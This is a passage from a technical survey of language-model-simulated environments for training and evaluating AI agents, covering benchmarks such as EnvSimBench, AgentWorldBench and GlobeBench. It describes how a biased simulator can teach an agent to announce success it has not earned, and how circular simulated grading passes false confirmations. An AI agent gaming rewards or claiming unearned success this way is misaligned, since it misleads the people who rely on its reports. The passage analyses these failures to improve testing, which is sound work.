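The simulator had instructions to "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open pages instead of relying on the summaries in the search results. The team tested the agent on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that involve collecting facts from the real web into a table. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of correct entries the agent found with the share of its entries that were correct. The 35-billion-parameter model's score rose from 34.0% to 50.3%, and a 397-billion-parameter model's score rose from 70.1% to 74.0%.

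The same smaller model reached 45.6% when it trained with a live search engine. This is the most striking result in the case for simulation, since training with the simulated engine prepared the agent better for the real web. However, the comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, and the engines also differed in that one was set up to withhold answers.

Both agents learned to search less, from about 5 searches per task to 3.5. The agent trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the one trained on live search dropped to 1.5 because the real summaries often contained enough information. A fairer test of simulation would add a third search engine that used ordinary code to search the same fictional databases and cut its summaries short. Without that comparison, the result is stronger evidence for training under controlled, difficult conditions than for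 using a language model to create them.

### Useful practice and valid scores

The search experiment suggests that a simulated environment can be good enough to train an agent but not to test one. A search engine that hides answers is useful for practice, but a test on it would penalize an agent for relying on summaries that work well on the real web. In OfficeBench, the simulation can instead make a task too easy. An agent that succeeds after a hint about the lunch break might fail with the real calendar, which gives no hint.

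Yang and colleagues provide the mathematics for a more general answer. They write a predicted score as

r̂ = r + b + ξ

where *r* is the true score, *b* is bias, the error that remains after averaging, and ξ is random noise. Their training method makes several attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's average score from each one. The agent learns from these differences.

Suppose four attempts should score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the simulator adds 0.15 to each. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.65, but each score's difference from the average is unchanged, so the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from the true scores. The same error would matter in a test, where the reported average would be 0.15 too high.

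Some of the simulator's errors don't cancel out. If it favors only attempts that announce their own success, it changes the differences between attempts, and the agent learns to announce success. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, the limit on how close training gets to the best possible score includes a term that grows with the square of the largest bias, and further training doesn't shrink that term.

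Their remedy is to keep some reality in the loop. They run about 10% of the groups for real as well as predicting their scores, then fit a rising curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. The real groups also carry more weight in training, by a factor of

ρ = 1 + η² / η₀²

where η² is the current mean squared error of the corrected predictions and η₀² is its value at the end of a warm-up phase. If the error stays at its warm-up level, a real group counts twice as much as a predicted one. If it doubles, a real group counts three times as much. With these corrections, the faster training matched or beat training on real execution alone.

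*PhGPO* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has no such check. Its method records which tools tended to follow one another in successful runs and steers the agent towards those sequences. It simulates the tools in both training and evaluation to keep runs reproducible and avoid side effects. A Qwen3 model writes each tool's output and then decides whether the task is complete. In training, the agent earns reward for outputs without errors and for completed tasks.

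GPT-4o assigns the final score after reading the task, the agent's actions and the tool outputs. It is instructed to fail any result that the tool outputs don't support. This would be a sensible safeguard if the tools had run, but their outputs are also simulated text. If the simulator confirms a refund on the wrong order, GPT-4o finds support for the agent's claim and passes the run, and there is no database to check either model's output against.

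This makes the evaluation circular. Training rewards the agent for whatever the simulator accepts, including its mistakes, and the test then relies on the same kind of simulator. On Toolathlon, PhGPO completed 20.3% of tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, against 18.9% for the best competing method. The benchmark has 108 tasks, so a couple of extra false confirmations could account for the lead. Toolathlon is another name for Tool Decathlon, which Zuo and colleagues ran with executed tools, so their success rates and PhGPO's measure different things.

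Every method in the PhGPO comparison used the same simulated tools, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer. Li, Cai and colleagues also report how closely each agent's sequence of tools matched a known successful one, and PhGPO led on that measure by 25.3% to 21.3%. This measure doesn't depend on the judge accepting a simulated output, but it can't show that the tasks were completed, because an agent can call the right tools in the right sequence with the wrong order number.

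Supporters of simulation can reasonably reply that agents can train in simulation and take their final test in a real environment, as they did in Simia and Qwen-AgentWorld. Zuo and colleagues argue that testing in real environments, on tasks kept out of training, answers the worry that their agents had merely learned the simulator's quirks. This is convincing for the gains they report, because an agent that had learned only those quirks would not be expected to improve on MCPMark.

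The reply helps less when a tester chose simulation because the real system was closed or dangerous, as many safety auditors do. They can hold back some of the recorded sessions and check the simulator's answers against them, but the records cover only what earlier agents did. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes "hallucination drift", in which a simulator's answers move away from those of any real environment as an agent reaches situations that were not in the simulator's training data. A new agent that tries new approaches is the most likely to reach such situations.

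Some findings are still valid when a model simulates the environment. For example, the list of a refund agent's calls shows whether it looks up an order before paying, provided the simulated replies were realistic enough not to change its behaviour. But a simulator's confirmation is no evidence that the right customer received £40.

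## The case for dividing the environment between code and a model

The refund test could record the £40 in a working database and still let a language model write the customer's complaints. The grader can then check the database, while the model can produce replies that nobody could script in advance. Li and colleagues classify environments as symbolic or neural, depending on whether code or a neural network determines the transitions. Supporters of divided environments apply this distinction to each component separately.

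The main argument for dividing the environment is that different parts of the world follow different kinds of rules. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes physical, digital, social and scientific laws, and points out that real systems mix them. In the refund test, the order database follows program logic, while the customer's replies depend on her beliefs, her goals and social norms.

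τ-bench, with its shop database and simulated customer, already works this way. So does *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a vending-machine business and emails wholesalers. If a wholesaler exists in the real world, the benchmark looks up information about it and GPT-4o writes the reply. To buy anything, the agent has to send an email with the products, quantities, delivery address and account to charge. The simulation then delivers the goods a few days later and adds them to the agent's inventory.

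The harder question is where to divide the environment between code and a model. Builders have divided it by layer, by kind of change, by task and by individual tool call.

### Rules in code, descriptions from a model

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, put the facts and rules of a world in ordinary web code and let a language model describe it. The code layer, which they call physics, tracks things like inventories and positions and enforces rules such as keeping a locked door shut. The model's layer, which they call imagination, supplies descriptions, dialogue and style. At each step, the code runs first:

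Sφ' = f(Sφ, a)

Sψ' ~ π(· | Sφ')

Here *Sφ* is the physics, *Sψ* the imagination, *a* the action, *f* the program and π the language model. The "~" means that the model's text is sampled from many possible texts. In the refund test, the program would record or refuse the refund before the model worded the reply, so the model would not have to infer from the conversation whether the refund had happened, which the simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* has to do.

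*AgentGarten* (2026) uses the same order for visual scenes. Code moves the objects, and then a neural network draws what the agent sees. The code never takes the drawn images as input, so drawing errors can't build up in the state. Those errors can still affect the state indirectly, because an agent that sees the wrong picture may take the wrong action.

In Web World Models, the two layers exchange information through a typed interface, a fixed list of fields, each with a set type of value. For example, when the model generates an item, it may have to fill in the weight and cost that the program needs.

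One of the demonstrations, *AI Spire*, is a card game in which the player fights a series of enemies. A program tracks health, energy, the deck and the turns. After winning a fight, the player can choose one of three newly generated cards or wish for a custom one, such as a fireball that burns the enemy badly and also freezes it. A wish goes through four steps:

1. The program sends the player's wish to Gemini Flash, a Google language model, along with the required card format.
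2. The model returns a name, a description and a set of effect codes, which are short commands that the program understands. For the fireball, it picks an amount of burn and adds the freezing effect.
3. A schema check confirms that the card has the right fields, that its cost is a whole number and that its type is attack, skill or power.
4. The program adds the card to the deck. When the player uses it, the program turns the effect codes into changes to the enemy's status.

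If the model is unavailable, the game offers stored sample cards instead.

The model can invent a card but not a new kind of effect, which keeps the game playable. However, the model writes both the card's description and its effect codes, and a schema check doesn't test whether they match. One generated card, "Echoing Blade", deals 7 damage and recovers an attack card from the discard pile. If its effect codes had included only the damage, the card would still have passed the check, and the player would have found the mistake only by using the card.

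Another demonstration, *Galaxy Travel Atlas*, has too many planets to store in advance. It converts each planet's coordinates into a seed, which fixes the planet's physical features and is also supposed to fix the model's random choices, so that a returning traveller finds the same place. The features will match because code computes them, but the text the model writes may not. In *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026), which deals with historical simulations, a language model reproduced its output exactly only under tightly fixed conditions, and some numerical differences between types of hardware remained. The atlas also saves its generated text in files, which is a more dependable way to keep it the same.

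When the agent changes something, the pages that describe it should change too. An order page, for example, should read differently after a refund. A tester who saves generated pages therefore needs to index them by the relevant facts, such as the refund status, as well as by address.

A third demonstration, the particle simulation *AI Alchemy*, goes further by letting the model write rules. When two materials meet for the first time, the model proposes what they produce. The program applies that answer from then on, which makes the rule repeatable but also makes a poor first answer permanent.

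These demonstrations show that divided worlds can run and can stay usable when the model fails. Feng and colleagues don't measure how often the generated text contradicts the state, so they offer a design more than evidence that the design works for testing agents.

### Exact effects and uncertain ones

If a pizza shop buys a better oven, its bank balance falls by a known amount, but nobody knows exactly how many extra customers will come. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate changes that can be calculated exactly from those that can't. The system learns a simulation of a business so that an agent can try out decisions before making them. A test environment also has to get both kinds of change right.

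Write *d* for the quantities that follow exact rules and *u* for the uncertain ones. The probability of what happens next then splits into two parts:

p(d', u' | d, u, a) = p(d' | d, u, a) × p(u' | d, d', u, a)

Code computes the changes that have only one possible result. Once those are known, the model chooses among the outcomes that are still possible, according to how likely each one is. For example, after a shop pays for a new oven, the model draws the number of customers from a range that takes the oven into account.

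The language model GPT-4.1-mini writes the code from the environment's documentation. Some functions apply the agent's actions, others apply changes that happen whatever the agent does, such as paying salaries, and others check whether an action's preconditions are met, so that it is possible. The system then runs this code on recorded transitions to find crashes, wrong results and preconditions that are too strict or too loose. For each error, GPT-4.1-mini proposes several repairs, each of which adds, removes or replaces one function. The system keeps a repair only if it also improves predictions on other recorded transitions, because a change that fixes one case may be wrong in general.

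The system models the uncertain quantities with a Bayesian network, a map of which quantities directly influence which others. The language model suggests plausible links, and a search then adjusts them to fit the recorded data while favouring simpler maps. Neural networks learn the range of likely values for each quantity. No language model runs once the copy is finished, so both halves are computed, one with exact rules and the other with random draws.

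In the first experiment, a planner managed the stock and prices of a simulated coffee shop for 50 days. All versions used exact code for the fixed effects and differed only in how they handled uncertainty. With the full network, the planner finished with an average budget of 9,951. When the model predicted each quantity independently, the average was 4,853, and some runs ended in bankruptcy. A version that linked the quantities in one randomly ordered chain finished with 988. The full search found that satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, which wasn't in the shop's description, but it also added a false link between the coffee and milk stocks.

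The second experiment used a theme park, where the planner builds rides, runs shops and hires staff. Lymperopoulos and colleagues trained the system on 84 recorded games from seven park layouts, then ran each planner 36 times on three other layouts. The table shows the average error in predicting uncertain quantities, on a standardised scale, and how often the park went 50 days without bankruptcy. WALL-E is an earlier method in which a language model predicts the next state and code checks whether the action is allowed.

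| How the copy predicts the park | Error on uncertain quantities | Parks surviving 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| CASSANDRA's full network | 0.248 | 95% |
| Quantities linked in a random chain | 0.249 | 47% |
| Each quantity predicted independently | 0.254 | 29% |
| WALL-E | 0.515 | 27% |

The first three rows have almost identical errors but very different survival rates. The coffee-shop predictions followed the same pattern. An average error doesn't show whether the quantities move together. If a model draws customer numbers and sales independently, it can produce a quiet day with record sales, and a planner that relies on such days will run out of money. A refund test could have the same fault if it drew the numbers of late parcels and complaints independently.

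The comparison with WALL-E is less clear. Both planners had about an hour for each action, but WALL-E took 222 seconds to predict one transition and CASSANDRA took 11, so CASSANDRA's planner could try many more possibilities. WALL-E's language model also predicted the exactly determined numbers better than CASSANDRA's code did, with an average error of 0.084 against 0.176, but it was worse at predicting categories and produced impossible values more often. As in Agent World Model, a language model wrote CASSANDRA's code, and the code was only as exact as the rules the language model had found.

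CASSANDRA also needs somebody to specify in advance which quantities are exact and which are uncertain. That is easy for an account balance but harder for a courier's delivery estimate, which may come from a strict formula that the shop doesn't know. A Bayesian network can predict that a customer will be annoyed, but it can't write her email. A tester could use the network to set her mood and a language model to write the email.

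### Choosing by task

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a September report from Alibaba's MAI Team, describes an agent that carries out tasks across several phone apps. The team sends each task to one of three environments:

- Programmatic sandboxes run tool calls on structured app databases. They handle tasks with well-defined, repeatable state changes, and they are fast and easy to reset.
- A language-model simulator handles unusual interactions that would be difficult to program. Its answers can conflict with earlier actions, so the team checks each run before using it.
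- Real phones handle tasks that depend on permissions, logged-in accounts or live services. They cost more, are difficult to reset and can't run in large numbers.

All three use compatible formats for actions and results, so their runs can go into the same training data. The team doesn't treat the three as equally reliable, and it separates failed tasks from invalid runs. An agent that books the wrong train has failed the task, but the run is still informative. If the simulator loses an earlier booking, the run is poor evidence about the agent, whether the agent succeeds or fails.

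Giving a whole task to one environment avoids contradictions between real and simulated tools, but that environment must then handle parts of the task with different needs. The kettle refund, for example, involves routine database changes, an unpredictable customer and a live courier page. The allocation rule also lacks a direct test, since the report's ablation studies, which change one ingredient at a time, cover the reward design and the software around the model but not the mix of environments.

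### Choosing by tool call

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, can make the choice each time an agent calls a tool. ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations* describes an experimental feature that intercepts the call and works through three options in order:

1. It looks for a preset answer, which can be a fixed result or an error. A preset can apply to every call or only to certain arguments, such as one order number. It can also apply with a set probability or after a delay. The simulator uses the first preset that applies.
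2. If no preset applies, a language model generates an answer from the tool's specification and the earlier calls.
3. If the tester hasn't listed the tool for simulation, the real tool runs.

For the refund agent, a tester could make the payment tool return "Payment declined" for the kettle order, have a model answer tracking queries and keep the real policy search. Reusing a random seed makes the same random failures recur in the next test, but the wording of generated answers can still vary. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* describes a similar simulator in a commercial service, which can return mock data, an error or a slow response.

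The third option is risky in a safety test. If the tester forgets to list the payment tool, the agent sends real refunds. It would be safer to block every unlisted tool and require the tester to approve the ones that may run.

To help keep generated answers consistent, ADK also works out which tools depend on one another and keeps a list of the objects created during the session. A lookup should find an order the agent created earlier and return a "not found" error for one that nobody created. The tester can also supply a snapshot of the database or records of earlier runs. This information makes contradictions less likely but doesn't rule them out, because a language model still writes the answers.

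Routing by call can itself create contradictions when two tools share state. Suppose the tester simulates the refund tool but leaves the order lookup real. The refund tool returns "Refund of £40 accepted", but the lookup reads the unchanged database and shows no refund. A careful agent might try again, and the transcript would then show two refunds for the same order. Tools that read and write the same facts should therefore use the same source.

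An environment can also route each call by whether it has a similar recording. Firefly, the collection of recorded tool outputs from Lu and colleagues, returns an error if no recording is close enough to the agent's request. In that case, *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning for groups, gives the eight most similar recordings to a language model and asks it for a plausible answer. This keeps an agent from failing just because it spelled a city differently, but the agent may receive details of a hotel that doesn't exist. The benchmark logs these calls so that researchers can later get real answers for them.

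### Where generated text meets stored facts

A divided environment can go wrong even when its database and its language model both work well, because facts have to pass between them. The generated text may contradict the stored state. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* gives the example of a product that costs $49 on one page and $59 on another. The text can also include an offer that the code doesn't allow, such as a discount that the checkout can't apply.

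Suppose the refund agent has just refunded the kettle. The program has recorded a £40 refund against the order with the status "pending", and the shop's rules require the customer to return the kettle. A language model now writes the refund service's reply to the agent. The schema requires a numeric amount, a status of "pending", "completed" or "declined", and a message, which can be any text. The table shows five possible mistakes, each with the other fields correct.

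| What the model writes | Schema check | Comparison of amount and status with the database |
|---|---|---|
| Amount: "forty pounds" | Rejects it | Not needed |
| Amount: 45 | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Status: "completed" | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Message: "The money is already in her account." | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Message: "She can keep the kettle." | Accepts it | Accepts it |

A schema check, like the one in Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, stops malformed answers before they reach the agent, but it catches only the first mistake. Comparing the fields with the database catches two more. The last two mistakes are in free text, and neither check tests what the text means. If the agent relays the service's message that the customer can keep the kettle, the program may later record an overdue return, and a grader could blame the agent for relaying it.

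One remedy is to have code insert the amounts, dates and statuses so that the model writes only the surrounding words, though the model could still add a false promise. The tester could also give the model a list of offers that the program can carry out, as AI Spire does with effect codes, and have it choose one and write the message from that. A second language model could then check the message for claims that aren't on the list, though it would sometimes miss one.

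*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) suggests that variation between runs is acceptable as long as it doesn't change the next state in a relevant way. That standard allows different wordings of the same refund notice, but not a false claim that the money has arrived, because the agent may then close the case too early.

Generated content needs stricter checks when it can change the database. On the websites in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, code handles ordinary steps such as scrolling and typing. When the agent does something with a lasting effect, such as submitting an order, a language model proposes a change to the database. Code accepts the change only if the action is allowed at that point, the change touches only permitted fields, the new values fit the database's format, and general rules such as access permissions still hold. Otherwise the database stays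 unchanged and the log records a violation. The simulator that Long and colleagues build from old logs likewise proposes changes to declared parts of the state and can try them out first.

With these checks, the simulator's state fidelity to a reference run was 96.3%, compared with 88.2% when the model's changes went unchecked. In a separate experiment, removing the checks during training cut the agent's success rate on new websites from 58.7% to 48.1%. A language model that simulated every step had slightly higher fidelity, at 97.1%, but it used 22,400 tokens per run, compared with 3,900 when the work was divided between code and a model.

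That experiment provides little evidence about running everything as code. Its code-only version scored 71.5%, but it never changed the database, so a submitted order would not have been saved. A fairer comparison would include a version in which ordinary code made the changes.

Validation also can't guarantee that an accepted change is correct. An incorrect refund of £35 can fit the format and change the right field, so it passes unless a rule ties the refund to the price paid. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) uses rules more flexibly. A language model predicts several possible next states, and executable rules rerank them, strongly penalizing those that break a rule. The reranking works even if the model doesn't follow instructions in its prompt, but it also depends on finding the right rules.

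*STORY2GAME* (2025) deals with unsupported promises by extending the code. A language model writes a story for a text adventure, and the system generates code for the actions the story needs, adding more when the player tries something new. This suits a game, but in an agent test it could give two agents different rules and make their scores hard to compare. A tester could instead log each unsupported promise, exclude the affected runs and add the missing code before the next round.

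Some contradictions belong in a test because they also happen in real use. Stripe's live service can report a successful refund that later fails, and a real customer may misremember when her parcel came. A tester can create the customer's mistake by storing the true delivery date in the database and a wrong one in the customer's private brief. The grader can then tell this intended mistake from one that the simulator introduced.

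## How accuracy falls as an action changes more of the state

In the simplest test of a simulator's accuracy, a model receives the state before a single action and predicts what the action will do. Language models track the state almost perfectly when the action changes nothing, but they are usually wrong when it changes several things at once.

### Predicting one tool call

The most detailed evidence comes from *EnvSimBench*, published in May 2026. The researchers had an agent use the tools in each of EnvScaler's 191 executable environments while a program recorded the state before and after every call. They then chose 400 of these calls, such as blocking dates in a booking calendar or checking a one-time password, from 167 of the environments.

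For each call, the model receives the full current state, the call with its arguments, and the tool's code. It has to predict the message that the tool returns and list every change to the stored data. A program applies the listed changes to the old state, and the benchmark then gives two scores of 1 or 0:

message match = 1 if ô = o

state match = 1 if Apply(s, Δ̂) = s'

Here *o* is the tool's real message, *ô* the predicted message, *s* the old state, Δ̂ the predicted list of changes and *s'* the state after the real tool ran. Both scores require exact equality, so a model that predicts only four of five changes correctly scores 0 for the state.

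The researchers tested seven models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7. On the 100 calls that changed nothing, every model's state match was at least 99%. On the 300 calls that changed something, state match ranged from 10% for DeepSeek to 23% for Qwen. The overall scores, 32.5% to 42.3%, are higher only because a quarter of the calls change nothing, so even a simulator that always answered "no change" would score 25%.

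The table shows the lowest and highest state match among the seven models, in per cent. The researchers also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. For comparison, the last column shows the score of a hypothetical model that has a two-in-three chance of getting each change right, independently of the others.

| Changes made by the call | Original 400 calls | Larger set | Imaginary model |
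|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100 | 98–100 | 100 |
| 1 | 36–72 | 53–81 | 67 |
| 2 | 8–28 | 22–39 | 44 |
| 3 | 24–36 | 0–30 | 30 |
| 4 | 6–30 | 11–19 | 20 |
| 5 | 0–4 | 1–6 | 13 |
| 6 | 0–8 | 3–9 | 9 |
| 7 | 6–50 | 6–24 | 6 |
| 8 | 0–25 | 0–7 | 4 |

Accuracy falls partly because a model that sometimes errs will seldom get a long list of changes entirely right. But in the larger set, the seven models on average do worse than the imaginary model at every count from two to six changes, so the individual changes in those calls also seem to be harder to predict.

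The models do better than the imaginary one at seven changes. In every call with seven or more changes that at least one model got right, the changes repeat a single pattern. For example, a call that blocks ten consecutive days in a calendar adds ten entries that differ only in their date. Another call overwrites every field of a reservation with values that the call itself supplies. Checking a one-time password makes only five changes, but they affect three different records and each needs its own reasoning. The number of changes seems to matter less than how many the model has to work out for itself.

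### A correct message and a wrong state

Suppose an agent calls the kettle shop's refund tool with the order number and the amount, £40. The code makes five changes, including the payment to the customer, but a simulator predicts only three of them.

| Stored fact | After the real tool runs | In the simulator's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | Refunded | Refunded |
| Amount refunded | £40 | £40 |
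| Customer's refunds this year | 3 | 3 |
| Customer's loyalty points | 160, after losing the 40 earned on the kettle | 200 |
| Returns log | New entry: kettle due back in 14 days | No entry |

The real tool and the simulator both return "Refund of £40 accepted", but the simulator's state is wrong, so its message match is 1 and its state match is 0. Neither the agent, which reads only the message, nor a tester who reads the transcript can see the error. This silent corruption may make later answers wrong if they depend on that state.

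Silent corruption is common in *EnvSimBench*. On the 50 calls with five changes, GLM-5 predicted the right message 45 times and the right state once. When DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini predicted the wrong state on calls with one to five changes, the message was still right 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the number of changes. At six changes, this fell to between 23% and 72%, because the messages were wrong more often too.

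Claude and MiniMax had far fewer silent errors, but mainly because they got the format of the message wrong. For example, where a tool returned a structured record containing the words "Security not found", Claude returned only the words. A mismatched message is weak evidence that the state is wrong. On calls that failed, only 15% of Claude's messages matched, although all of its states were correct. A tester also needs the real message to notice a mismatch, and someone who relies on a simulator usually doesn't have it. Both problems cast doubt on the researchers' suggestion that such models may be safer simulators because their errors are easier to notice.

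The benchmark's real cases resemble the refund example. In one, a tool for returning borrowed equipment updates four fields and adds a log entry. Claude, Gemini, GLM-5 and MiniMax all predicted the same status for the equipment, one that sounds right for a lending system but appears nowhere in the code. Models left out new entries especially often. Among failed predictions for calls with at least three changes, where the real tool added something, models omitted the addition 68% to 79% of the time.

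Models also rejected valid calls for false reasons. When an agent submitted three wildlife sightings, Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them, treating valid latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of one another, although they were more than 11 days apart. In another case, DeepSeek refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress. In all these cases, the models seem to have relied on how such software usually works, even though they had the actual code and data.

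### How much the test itself explains

Some failures were unavoidable. The password tool records the current time, which a model can't read from the code. Qwen identified all five fields that the tool changes but gave a time about 34 seconds off, so it scored 0.

For the six models with reported figures, values of this kind, such as timestamps and record numbers generated from the clock, occur in 23% to 28% of the failed predictions with three or more changes. Counting all of those failures as successes would raise the six models' state match on these calls from 8–19% to roughly 30–42%. That correction is too generous, because many of the predictions have other faults. In the password case, the other six models got at least one more field wrong. Exact matching therefore makes the models look worse than they are, but it doesn't account for most of the failures. It may also exaggerate the particularly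 sharp drop at five changes, but the benchmark doesn't report how often these values occur at each number of changes.

The original benchmark has only four calls with 12 changes and five with nine, so a single call can move the score for either group by 20 points or more. But the larger set confirms that accuracy falls as a call makes more changes. On that set, the 95% interval for Gemini's accuracy is 72% to 88% for one change, 30% to 49% for two and about 2% to 10% for five.

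In the main runs, the models answered without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, state match on calls that changed the state was still low, ranging from 19.0% to 24.7%. DeepSeek improved most, from 10% to 19%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%. These figures are averages across calls that made different numbers of changes, so reasoning could still help more with some numbers of changes than with others.

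Reasoning had a much larger effect on Claude's messages. On the same calls, its message match rose from 12% to 61%, but its state match rose only from 17% to 20%. Reasoning mostly fixed the format, which made many more of the errors silent. With reasoning, at least 41% of Claude's predictions had the right message but the wrong state.

Training helped when a call made few changes. The researchers fine-tuned a small model with 4 billion parameters on recorded calls from other environments. It reached 80% accuracy on calls with one change, compared with 72% for the best of the seven large models, but only 2% on calls with five. When it replaced the larger models in the process that builds EnvScaler's environments, 204 environments passed the quality check instead of 191. The researchers acknowledge that this check is partly circular because it resembles the small model's training data.

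A more basic objection is that a tester who has the tool's code and the current state can run the code, as the researchers did to get their correct answers. The benchmark's scores therefore help identify what models get wrong, but they come from a situation in which nobody needs a simulator. In practice, a simulator usually has less information. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a realistic environment's state may be too large for one prompt. Even a tester who knows the whole state may then be unable to supply all of it, and the simulator could lack the record that determines the answer.

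### Predicting answers without the code

AgentWorldBench, the benchmark published with *Qwen-AgentWorld*, tests simulators in this more common situation. The simulator gets the real history of a session and predicts the environment's response to the agent's latest action. The benchmark's 2,170 questions come from recordings of five models working as agents on tasks from nine established benchmarks. The questions cover seven domains, including terminals, web pages and phone apps.

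GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with what the real environment returned and grades it from 1 to 5 on each of format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism, and quality (being complete without being wordy). The benchmark averages the grades and converts them to a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 70 is a fairly good average grade and doesn't mean that 70% of the predictions were right.

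Exact matching would be unfair here too, since no simulator can know which number a computer will assign to a new process. The Alibaba team therefore divides the content of an answer into three classes:

- Deterministic content has to match exactly. It includes the results of calculations and the contents of a file that the agent wrote earlier.
- Content that was in the environment before the agent arrived, such as the version of an installed program, only has to be plausible and in the right format.
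- Runtime metadata, such as timestamps and process numbers, only has to have a valid format and a reasonable value. If the real process number was 18204, then 42731 is just as good.

This is a sensible way to grade a simulator's skill, but a high grade doesn't make the simulator's answers safe to use in a test. For example, the second rule would accept any plausible delivery date for the kettle unless an earlier step had revealed the date.

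The next table shows scores by domain. The first column of figures gives the best score among the models the Alibaba team tested, including its own. The last two columns come from Long and colleagues, who tested a newer model on four of the domains in October 2026. They tested it first with the benchmark's standard prompt and then with Trace2Env, their method of consulting a worldbook built from old logs.

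| Domain | Best score, June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with Trace2Env |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 70.2 | 68.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tool calls | 70.1 | 70.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Software engineering | 68.5 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 70.6 |
| Android apps | 61.7 | 60.0 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Terminal | 59.2 | 53.7 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Web pages | 54.7 | 51.8 | 54.2 | 59.6 |
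| Web search | 37.8 | 37.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

Search has by far the lowest scores, although it changes nothing in the environment and would be one of the easiest actions to simulate if judged by state match. Its scores are low because the right answer depends on web pages that the simulator can't see and that keep changing. A simulator can therefore fail because it lacks facts as well as because it misses an action's effects.

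The size of the gap is less certain, because each domain has its own grading instructions. The instructions for search are particularly strict about facts. A prediction that contradicts the reference answer gets no credit for factual accuracy, even if it looks plausible. Comparisons between simulators are more reliable. When the team had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the same predictions, their grades differed from GPT-5.2's, but all three ranked the simulators in nearly the same order.

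The team also used code to check whether simulators return an error when an action should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4 did so in 88.7% of terminal cases and 84.5% of tool calls, but in only 65.4% of software-engineering cases. In *EnvSimBench*, where the models could read the code, none of them changed the state after a failed call. The two tests differ in other ways, but it makes sense that a model would be worse at detecting a broken rule that it has never seen.

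### Results from newer models

GPT-5.6 Sol is only about two to three points ahead of GPT-5.4 on terminals, Android apps and web pages, and slightly behind it on software engineering. Adding the worldbook made a bigger difference than the newer model did in three of the four domains, with a gain of almost ten points on terminals. On this benchmark, recorded examples of how a system behaves seem to help more than a newer model.

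Long and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on three EnvScaler environments: a diet planner, an online shop and an employee-benefits portal. It scored between 77 and 89 with the standard prompt, and between 85 and 98 with the worldbook. These environments come from the same collection as the calls in *EnvSimBench*, where state match was very low. The models and questions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Long and colleagues' grades also cover only what the agent sees, so they could miss silent corruption that state match detects.

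*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, given to the newest models. In October, the researchers put 1,632 questions to 20 models. They work at Patronus AI, which makes its own simulator. For each question, the model must predict the environment's response from the history of a session and a final action, without seeing the environment's code. The researchers got the correct answers by running the actions in an executable environment. Code grades the clear cases, and a language model grades the rest, such as a game result worded differently from the correct answer.

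GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6%, and Grok 4.6 scored 28.1%. The general-purpose models ran at high reasoning settings, so a lack of reasoning can't explain their scores. The smaller of Alibaba's two trained simulators scored 14.5%, and Patronus's own simulator came second to last with 5.2%.

Saban and colleagues also sorted the questions by how far the action's effects reach. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

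| What the action changes | Average of 20 models | GPT-6 Astra's score, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5 | |
| One thing that it names | 27.1 | |
| Two or more things, all of which it names | 27.5 | |
| At least one thing that it doesn't name | 5.1 | 34.3 |

The models did no worse when an action changed several things it named than when it changed one. Their scores fell sharply only when the action changed something it didn't name. In the refund example, the call names the order and the amount, but it also changes the loyalty points and the returns log, which it doesn't name. This fits the earlier finding that models can handle ten identical calendar entries but miss an extra log entry.

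The low scores in the last row, however, could reflect long sessions or long answers as much as the amount of state the action changes. Saban and colleagues say that their results don't separate these causes. Of the row's 977 questions, 945 are artificial audits that come at the end of long sessions and often require long answers, where a single wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. *EnvSimBench* found a similar weakness without any session history, so length is less likely to explain everything.

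The overall ranking also counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 questions, and nearly all refusals in the study came from safeguards against cyberattacks. It scored 26.4% overall, or about 45% on the questions it answered. The questions it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the 45% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 49.6%.

More than half of the wrong answers contained at least one value that contradicted the real value, and many of these answers looked normal. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that a player would craft an item, but the player had already used up the crafting quota, so the action failed. In one of the audits, the right answer depended on a number that had changed 49 times without ever appearing on screen. Astra worked out the correct value, 89, while Grok got 262. Grok then applied every rule correctly to that number, so its report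 was consistent but had the wrong votes, status and decision.

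## Whether errors build up over long tasks

A refund agent usually has to look up the order, check the policy, ask the customer a question, issue the refund and confirm it. The simulator writes each response after reading its own earlier ones, so if it invents a delivery date at step 2, that date stays in the history for the rest of the run. Chu and colleagues distinguish a simulator from a model that only predicts single steps because a simulator's predictions have to stay usable when each one builds on the last. Accuracy on single actions doesn't guarantee that.

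### The arithmetic of a long run

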